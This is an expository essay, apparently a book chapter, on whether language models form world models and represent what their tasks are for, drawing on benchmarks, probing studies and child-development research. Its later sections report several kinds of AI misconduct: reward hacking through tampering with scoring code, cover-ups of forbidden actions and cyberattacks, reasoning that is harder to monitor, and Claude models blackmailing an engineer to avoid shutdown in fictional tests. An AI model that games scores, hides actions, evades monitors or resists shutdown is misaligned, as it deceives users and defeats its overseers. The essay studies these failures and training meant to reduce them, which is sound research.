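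GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having the model list possible rules and then cross off those the evidence ruled out. The model could apparently generate the right hypothesis and test it, but did so only when the procedure required it.

Analogies test whether a learner can apply a rule to new material. In a 2024 study, Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave children, adults and language models puzzles such as "*ab* is to *ac* as *jk* is to what?" They then repeated the puzzles with Greek letters and a list of arbitrary symbols. The children and adults handled the unfamiliar symbols easily, but the models did not. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025, describes a similar result. She and Martha Lewis invented alphabets by reordering some letters or replacing letters with symbols. People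 did about as well with these as with the normal alphabet, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

These results also come from old models. ARC-AGI-2 is a newer, harder test of the same kind of skill. The solver has to infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to another grid. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning system in that year's competition scored 91.25%, up from the previous winner's 24.03%. A high score can overstate a system's grasp of the concepts, since models sometimes get the right grid by a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend. But the claim that AI systems can't work out a new abstract rule from a few examples is much harder to defend than in 2024.

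### Revision in the conversation and in the weights

A language model can revise the information in its context or in its weights. The context is the text it is currently processing, including new evidence and its own earlier reasoning. Changes to the context take effect at once but disappear when the conversation ends unless someone saves the text. Changes to the weights last, but they require further training, and most models' weights stay fixed while people use them.

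Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in simulated text environments. A model reads what has happened so far and an action, such as opening a drawer, then predicts the environment's response. The researchers tested leading models with no examples and with three examples in the context, and fine-tuned two small models on tens of thousands of recorded runs. The table gives the percentage of responses predicted exactly.

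| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Small model (Qwen2.5-7B), fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science tasks (SciWorld) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

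Li and colleagues conclude that language models can quickly adapt their rules for how an environment changes. But a prediction counts as correct only if it exactly matches the environment's actual reply, so a model can also score higher by learning how the replies are worded, and the scores don't separate the two kinds of gain. GPT-5 rose from 13.1% to 49.4% on the science tasks after three examples. It probably learned mostly the wording, since three examples can hardly have taught it that much science.

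The fine-tuned models learned more than wording. Agents planned whole series of actions in the small model's simulated household, and the same actions then worked in the real environment 96% as often as the agents' ordinary attempts there. The model also handled types of room that were not in its training data. In the online shop, the planned actions worked only 67% as often as ordinary attempts, because the model could not predict what a search would return. When the simulation started from real search results, one agent's figure rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

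The model's accuracy depended on which agents' runs it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained one version for the science tasks only on runs by GPT-4o, a fairly capable agent. Plans that the weaker GPT-4o-mini made inside that version worked in the real environment about half as often as its ordinary attempts (a ratio of 0.49). When the researchers replaced some of the runs with those of other agents, the ratio rose to 0.81. Weaker agents do odd things that GPT-4o seldom tries, so the first version's training data had few examples of what happens after them.

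The taxi network trained on random walks had a similar advantage over those trained on efficient routes. A toddler who bangs an avocado with a spoon collects the same kind of evidence, but he chooses his own actions, whereas these models learned from experiments that other systems carried out.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Fine-tuning on 40,000 runs can change many weights. Researchers have developed editing methods for correcting a single belief by finding where a network retrieves a fact and changing the weights there. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used such a method to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model had revised its model of the world, the edit should also have changed its other answers that depend on the tower's location and left the rest alone.

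| Question | Answer after a full revision | Does it differ from the old answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome | Yes, this is the edit itself |
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Yes |
| Which river runs near it? | The Tiber | Yes |
| Can you see it from Notre-Dame? | No | Yes |
| Whose company built it? | Gustave Eiffel's | No |

To answer the question about the river, a model has to combine the new fact with what it knows about Rome. If it does this step by step, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the edit may change its answer. But the model may also have learned a direct association between the tower and the Seine from thousands of guidebooks, and the edit doesn't change that association. The question about Notre-Dame is even harder if the model learned about the views from the cathedral separately.

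In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for such consequences and found that the editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on sentences naming the composer of an invented piece of music could not name the piece when given the composer. When the sentence was in the prompt, models could easily reverse it.

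These failures are evidence against the idea that a language model keeps one record for each thing, as Marcus thinks a world model should. They are weaker evidence that models can't revise their beliefs, because a person's beliefs rarely change like this. Someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would want to know whether engineers had moved it or every guidebook had been wrong. Those explanations have different consequences, and the edit doesn't give the model either one.

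Training works better when it gives a new fact more context. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on many invented documents that treated a false claim as true. The models often then used the claim in related reasoning and defended it when challenged, much as they did with real knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. So fine-tuning can teach a model a claim along with some of its consequences, but this method needs many documents, whereas a child may drop a theory of balance after trying a few blocks.

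### Exploring an unknown environment

Two recent benchmarks test the ability that Gopnik asked for, by putting a system in an environment without telling it the rules. In WorldTest, which Archana Warrier and colleagues proposed in October 2025, a person or an AI system first explores a small grid world with no score and no stated goal. The test then uses a changed version of that world and has three kinds of task: filling in hidden parts of a sequence of events, planning a way to a goal, and noticing when a rule has changed. The explorer doesn't know which kind will come up, so it can't prepare for just one.

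AutumnBench, the benchmark built on this plan, has 43 environments and 129 tasks. Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with three leading models of 2025, and the people did better. More computing power helped the models in some environments but not others. People also made more use of the option to restart the world, which lets an experimenter repeat a test from the same starting point.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. In July, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the games. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the program that connects the model to the game), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

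The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns and compresses it when it gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

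More reasoning effort helped Astra a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the other. This suggests that Astra could work out the games with either harness, but had to work them out again whenever it lost its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when keeping earlier reasoning tripled its score. It solved all six levels of the game that had stopped every model at the first.

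*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the gap. The higher score does belong to the model and the harness together. But as ARC Prize describes it, the harness adds memory, not knowledge of the games, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too. The higher score therefore seems fairer to compare with people's. The lower one shows that Astra is still poor at deciding what to write down. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a harness of this kind, while the best entry in the open competition, whose winning systems can run offline, scored 72.56%.

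Astra also experimented efficiently, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. If that is right, Astra had something close to what Mitchell means by a world model, a compressed description that it could use to simulate what would happen next.

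A model's account of its own reasoning can be false, as Claude's was when it explained how it had added two numbers. But the two harnesses provide a rough intervention on Astra's record of its reasoning. When the standard harness removed that record, the score dropped by at least 36 points, so the record did affect how Astra played. The comparison can't show whether the rules in the record mattered or something less impressive, such as a list of moves already tried.

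This meets much of Gopnik's standard. Astra explored on its own and revised its account of each game based on what it found. But Gopnik asked for exploration of the real world, and these games are small and people designed them to be solvable. The revisions also happened only in Astra's context, so unless someone saves the record, it starts the next game with the same weights and no memory of the last one. A child who has learned that some machines need two blickets applies that idea to the next machine.

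### Are the comparisons fair?

Mitchell argues that people who test AI should borrow their methods from research on babies and animals, which can't explain themselves either. She proposes six principles:

1. Watch for the tendency to see human traits in other creatures and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and run controls for other explanations.
3. Vary the test, to see whether the ability survives.
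4. Ask how the system reached its answer.
5. Separate competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it in a particular test).
6. Study the failures, and publish results that go against the hypothesis.

Her example for the second is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been reading people's expressions.

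The unintended clues that help a language model pass a test often come from its training data. Psychologists have published papers about blicket detectors for decades, so a model that solves the standard task may be drawing on descriptions of it. The two-blicket version is a better test because the usual answer is wrong there. ARC-AGI-3 guards against memorised solutions by scoring models on a semi-private set of games, although a developer could still train a model on similar games.

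Results from children need controls as well. Mitchell describes how another group re-examined the 2007 study in which babies preferred a character that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. The climber had bounced at the top after being helped, but not after being pushed down. When it bounced in both cases, babies chose the two characters equally often. The tool study has not had comparable scrutiny, and its 42 children are a small sample for judging what children in general can do.

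The fifth principle matters most for these comparisons, and it can favour either side. In the tool study, the children watched animations, while the models had only text, in which the tempting answer "ruler" often appears near "compass". Mitchell's group found that models given puzzles as images sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. Scores from such tests understate what the models can infer, much as Piaget's test with a toy hidden under a cloth may have understated what babies knew. The results from ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses show how large this effect can be.

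Mitchell's principles are also a reason for caution about Astra's success. People naturally picture a scientist at work when they read a list of rules that a model has written, just as they see happiness in a monkey's bared teeth, which signal terror. Researchers could learn more about Astra's methods from the games it failed with the standard harness than from its near-perfect score. Those games could show whether it repeated experiments mainly because it had lost its memory of the results, or failed to revise a wrong rule after seeing evidence against it.

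## Do AI systems represent what their tasks are for?

Doctors often place a small ruler beside a worrying mole before photographing it. In 2018, Akhila Narla and colleagues reported that a network they had trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant was more likely to label a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. In the training set, photographs of cancers had contained rulers more often than the others.

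A ruler was good evidence for matching the labels in that set, but it was nearly worthless for diagnosis. It reflects what a doctor already suspects, and someone who photographs a mole at home probably won't include one. More knowledge of the world would not have been enough to fix this. A person who understood both skin and clinics would know why the rulers were there, and would be right to use them in a contest to match the labels. A diagnostic system should ignore them because a diagnosis is supposed to tell people something they don't already know.

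Researchers call this shortcut learning. A network learns a rule that works on its training examples, and on test examples from the same source, but fails elsewhere. The skin-lesion network was trained only on pictures and labels, so it had no way to learn what the labels were for.

A system can represent which task it is doing, what outcome would complete it, and what the person who set it wants. It can easily represent one of these without the others, as three examples show.

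| Request | Which task | What completes it | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify this skin photograph | Choosing between two labels | A label that matches the doctors' | To catch cancers early |
| Put the guest list in order | Sorting names | A list that runs from A to Z | To find guests quickly at the door |
| Make this program faster | Editing code | A lower time on the test | The same work done in less time |

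If asked to sort a guest list on which two guests appear twice, someone who knows what the list is for will mention the duplicates, whereas a system that represents only the sorting will leave them side by side without comment.

### Which task is this?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then ends with Peru, the model will answer Lima. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that a model often works as if it compresses the examples into a single set of activations, called a task vector, and then answers using only this vector and the new question.

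The way to test this is to move the vector into a prompt that has no examples. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) does so with an invented operation, written with the sign @, that means "copy the first number", so that 14 @ 37 = 14. A model that sees only "52 @ 18 =" can't tell what to do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model 100 prompts, each with 60 solved examples and one unsolved question.
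2. Record the activations at the last equals sign in each layer, and average them over the prompts.
3. Give the model a question without examples, and replace its activations at the equals sign in one layer with the average for that layer.
4. Repeat this with 100 questions, and keep the layer that produces the most correct answers.

Averaging the activations across prompts removes most of what is particular to each prompt, such as its numbers, and leaves what the prompts have in common. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successful if it brings the model's accuracy close to what it achieves with examples, and above what it achieves without them. For example, if a model scored 5% on questions alone, 95% with examples and 90% with the vector, the vector would pass. Passing shows that the model uses the activations, which a probe's success does not show.

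It is less clear what the vector contains. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors also work in models that handle images, and that they form even in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. But the paper describes their mechanism as poorly understood, and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector would be more like one blended example than a statement of the rule.

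A task vector also need not encode why someone made the request. The same activations could produce "Lima" for someone writing a quiz and someone booking a flight, even though the traveler may need to know which airport is open.

Coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 can show in more detail how models classify tasks. The ConceptARC benchmark groups such puzzles by the idea behind them, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the benchmark's 16 ideas, and recorded several models' activations after three examples of each puzzle. They measured how often two puzzles that shared a property had more similar activations than two that did not. Chance would be 50%.

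In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, had more similar activations than the comparison pair 73.4% of the time. The figure was 64.5% for puzzles designed to test the same idea. Appearance explained little of the result for operations, which was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model's activations reflected what to do to the objects more than the idea the puzzle was meant to test.

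That need not be a fault, because people who weren't given the 16 intended ideas might also group the puzzles by what they have to do to solve them. An independent annotator named the intended idea for 96.75% of the puzzles, but chose from a list of the 16. Mondorf and colleagues also point out that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't change the activations to see whether the model would then apply a different operation.

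### A goal on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for an internal representation of a goal in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls, one move at a time. It received the whole grid as text, with one token for each square.

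The model chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Its results didn't reliably change when the researchers mirrored or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so the model is unlikely to have simply favoured certain directions.

They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), though with only about 100 pairs of runs, that gap could be chance.

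Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which might lead a person to pick up a key just in case. But a person who could see the whole grid would notice that it had no door.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A non-linear probe, a small neural network, got roughly 70% to 75% of the squares right. A linear probe got at most 39% right, on grids of 11 by 11 squares. The non-linear probe found the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess at the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It identified walls much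 less accurately.

The map in the model's activations is not impressive, because it is a blurred copy of the complete grid in the prompt. It would be more interesting if the model had kept the goal and its own position but lost the walls, since that would show that it keeps information relevant to the task. The results look like that, but the rare types of square were repeated in the probe's training data until all types were equally common. This alone would make a probe readily label squares as the goal, so some of the pattern may come from the probe.

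They next asked whether the model's moves made sense on the map decoded from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, ranging from 37% in mazes to 88% in grids with few walls. The model may have been pursuing the goal competently but with an inaccurate map.

Some of the 58% must be luck, since in open space two of the four possible moves often lead closer to any given square. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one did, at about 87% against 82.5%, whereas the decoded map should have predicted them better if it was guiding the model. It did so only when the researchers accepted moves that suited any of several likely positions, and a looser standard lets in more moves whatever the model is doing.

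The map also changed as the model reasoned. After reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. At best, that decoder predicted the next five moves exactly 7.3% of the time, which is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but only weak evidence of a multi-step plan.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's internal map by replacing its activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was on another square. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Doing this where the model reads the grid is close to giving it a different grid. By contrast,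 editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves to match. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and a more distributed edit might work. So far, there is fair evidence that the model represents roughly where the goal is, but little evidence that it uses the representation the probes found to choose its moves.

### The rule the puzzle-maker had in mind

The prompt told the model where the goal square was, but in a puzzle without instructions, the solver has to guess the intended rule, because a few examples always fit more than one. To find out how often AI systems guess it, Mitchell's group gave 480 of the original ConceptARC puzzles to three reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The group asked the models for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. Members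 of the team then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the highest and the lowest object. The models received each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, which were arbitrary labels for colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour digit, and delete the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong grid for the test. The order of the digits happened to fit the examples, but it had nothing to do with what the puzzle was about.

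Shortcuts of this kind often gave the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it using a rule about how often each number appeared. The table shows the results for models that could also run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids, given digits | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, given pictures | Intended rule found, given pictures |
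|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People who solved the same puzzles from pictures got 73% of the grids right, and they gave an unintended or wrong rule for only about 7% of their correct answers. o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but judging by the rules it gave, it found the intended rule less often. When the models worked from pictures, all three found the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid, so accuracy alone understated how often they found the rule.

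The human figure is less certain than it looks, because about 19% of the rules that went with correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge. The comparison is also uneven because people saw colours, and a person given rows of digits might well look for patterns in them. Beger and colleagues accept that this is untested, but reply that other researchers had taken high scores on digits as evidence of humanlike abstraction, which the scores don't support.

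A model's stated rule might also have little to do with how it reached its answer, as with Claude's account of how it added two numbers. Here the finished grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined, so the rules are probably a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles. But when each model solved a subset of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

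The examples fit both "highest and lowest" and a sorting procedure with a tie-break, so a solver that chooses the sorting procedure has made no logical error. People prefer "highest and lowest" because they know what sort of thing another person would build a puzzle around. But an unintended rule like the sorting procedure can fail on new cases. Mondorf and colleagues made a larger set of puzzles that can test for this, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of three. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

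Occasional errors explain some of that gap. A model that had the right rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would complete all ten only 60% of the time. But a separate experiment suggests that partial rules also contribute. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a tiny network from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, it fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it fully solved 58%, more than any of the language models. More examples rule out more of the unintended rules, so a learner has less need to guess which rule the puzzle-maker meant.

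### Knowing the purpose and acting on it

Language models usually have much more information about a task's purpose than examples alone provide. A user can tell them what the task is for, and their training data includes countless descriptions of why people do things. Yet METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task's set-up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the models showed awareness that users did not want this, and rejected such strategies when asked about them.

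Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program run faster, and a test measures how long the program takes. The agent could improve the program or alter the clock. If it alters the clock but agrees, when the user asks, that nobody would want this, it can represent the purpose of the task. Its failure differs from that of the skin-lesion network, which had no information about purposes.

The way developers train these models could produce such a split. A model learns mostly from text how to describe what people want. Later training by trial and error reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including altering the clock if the checker doesn't detect it. The model can go through this later training without losing its knowledge of what users want or having to use it.

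METR concludes that such models understand what users want but seem misaligned with it. The evidence doesn't show what happens while the model is altering the clock. The model might represent the user's purpose at that moment, with other influences outweighing it. Or it might work out the purpose only when someone asks, much as a language model can look up who has the jam in a story only when it reaches the question. Researchers could hope to detect a conflict as it happens only in the first case, because the second involves no conflict. Under the six criteria, both are failures of use, since the model has the information but its conduct doesn't depend on it.

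This persists in more capable models. In December 2026, Lindsey listed recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A cover-up is some evidence that a system represents what people would object to, because there is little reason to hide an action that nobody minds. But a network could also learn to hide its actions out of habit, if training had penalised only the misconduct that someone noticed.

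Reading a model's written reasoning has been a convenient way to study whether it represents what its task is for, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers will increasingly have to examine a model's activations to learn whether it represented its user's purpose when it acted.

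### Training on reasons

If a model can know what a task is for without acting on that knowledge, developers need to know what kind of training makes it act on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, addresses a related problem. Earlier Claude models, placed in fictional dilemmas, had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In three tests where an agent has a goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

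The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers in which an AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then had a model answer such dilemmas with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about its role and to act openly, and removed the instructions before training on the answers. These answers showed the same good behaviour, but more of them explained why it was right.

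They also tried training data in which the AI gave advice on a dilemma that a user described, instead of facing one itself. The advice was consistent with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
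| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final revision | – | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best set of test-like dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training only on the dilemmas had not improved such audits. Most of the benefit disappeared without the final step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely (last row).

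One possible reason is that examples of good behaviour alone are consistent with too many rules. A model trained on an example of an AI declining to exploit an engineer's affair could learn never to coerce people, or it could learn only to leave affairs out of emails. Explaining why the AI declined identifies the feature that matters, just as knowing the purpose of a diagnosis shows that the ruler is irrelevant.

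Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) test that idea more cleanly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, and then on examples of behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could generalise to different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Similarly, two trainees who watch a shop assistant turn away the same customers could learn different rules if one has read about age limits and the other about a dress code.

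Kutasov and colleagues favour an explanation that has less to do with purposes. They think Claude took the fictional dilemmas for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories tend to. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. So the training may have changed which character the model plays. A well-written character has reasons for what it does, and the experiments don't show whether the model learned those reasons or learned to play the sort of character who gives them. Some gap remained between the model and the character, since models trained this way gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

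The reasons in this study also concern conduct in general, and a model could learn them without getting better at working out what a particular user wants. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit scores if its training rewards that.

Seven months later, Lindsey gave a more sceptical view of alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend. He wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He made this judgement in a statement of research priorities, without experiments comparable to those of Kutasov and colleagues. But his team investigates misconduct in much newer models than those used in the experiments, which also relied mostly on fictional tests. Both views could be right if training on reasons generalises better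 than training on examples alone, but still not far enough.

### The same questions for toddlers

Toddlers who had only seen an adult try and fail to pull the dumbbell apart did it themselves, without instructions. A language model can describe many more purposes than any toddler can, including why someone would measure a mole. But much of the evidence that models grasp purposes comes from what they write rather than from actions like the toddlers'.

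Picking up the useless key resembles over-imitation, although children who copy useless steps may think the routine itself is the point. The models that METR describes, by contrast, could describe what the user wanted but did not do it. Many people do the same, such as students who copy their homework even though they usually know what it is for.

The comparison favours the toddlers in one respect, because they had no score to exploit. If they had been offered a sticker for every dumbbell that a machine counted as broken, some might have found a way to set off the machine without breaking one. Models that exploit scores were trained on many tasks in which only the score counted. A fairer test would be to give an agent a record of someone's failed attempts at a job, with no instructions and no score, and see whether it finishes what the person was trying to do.
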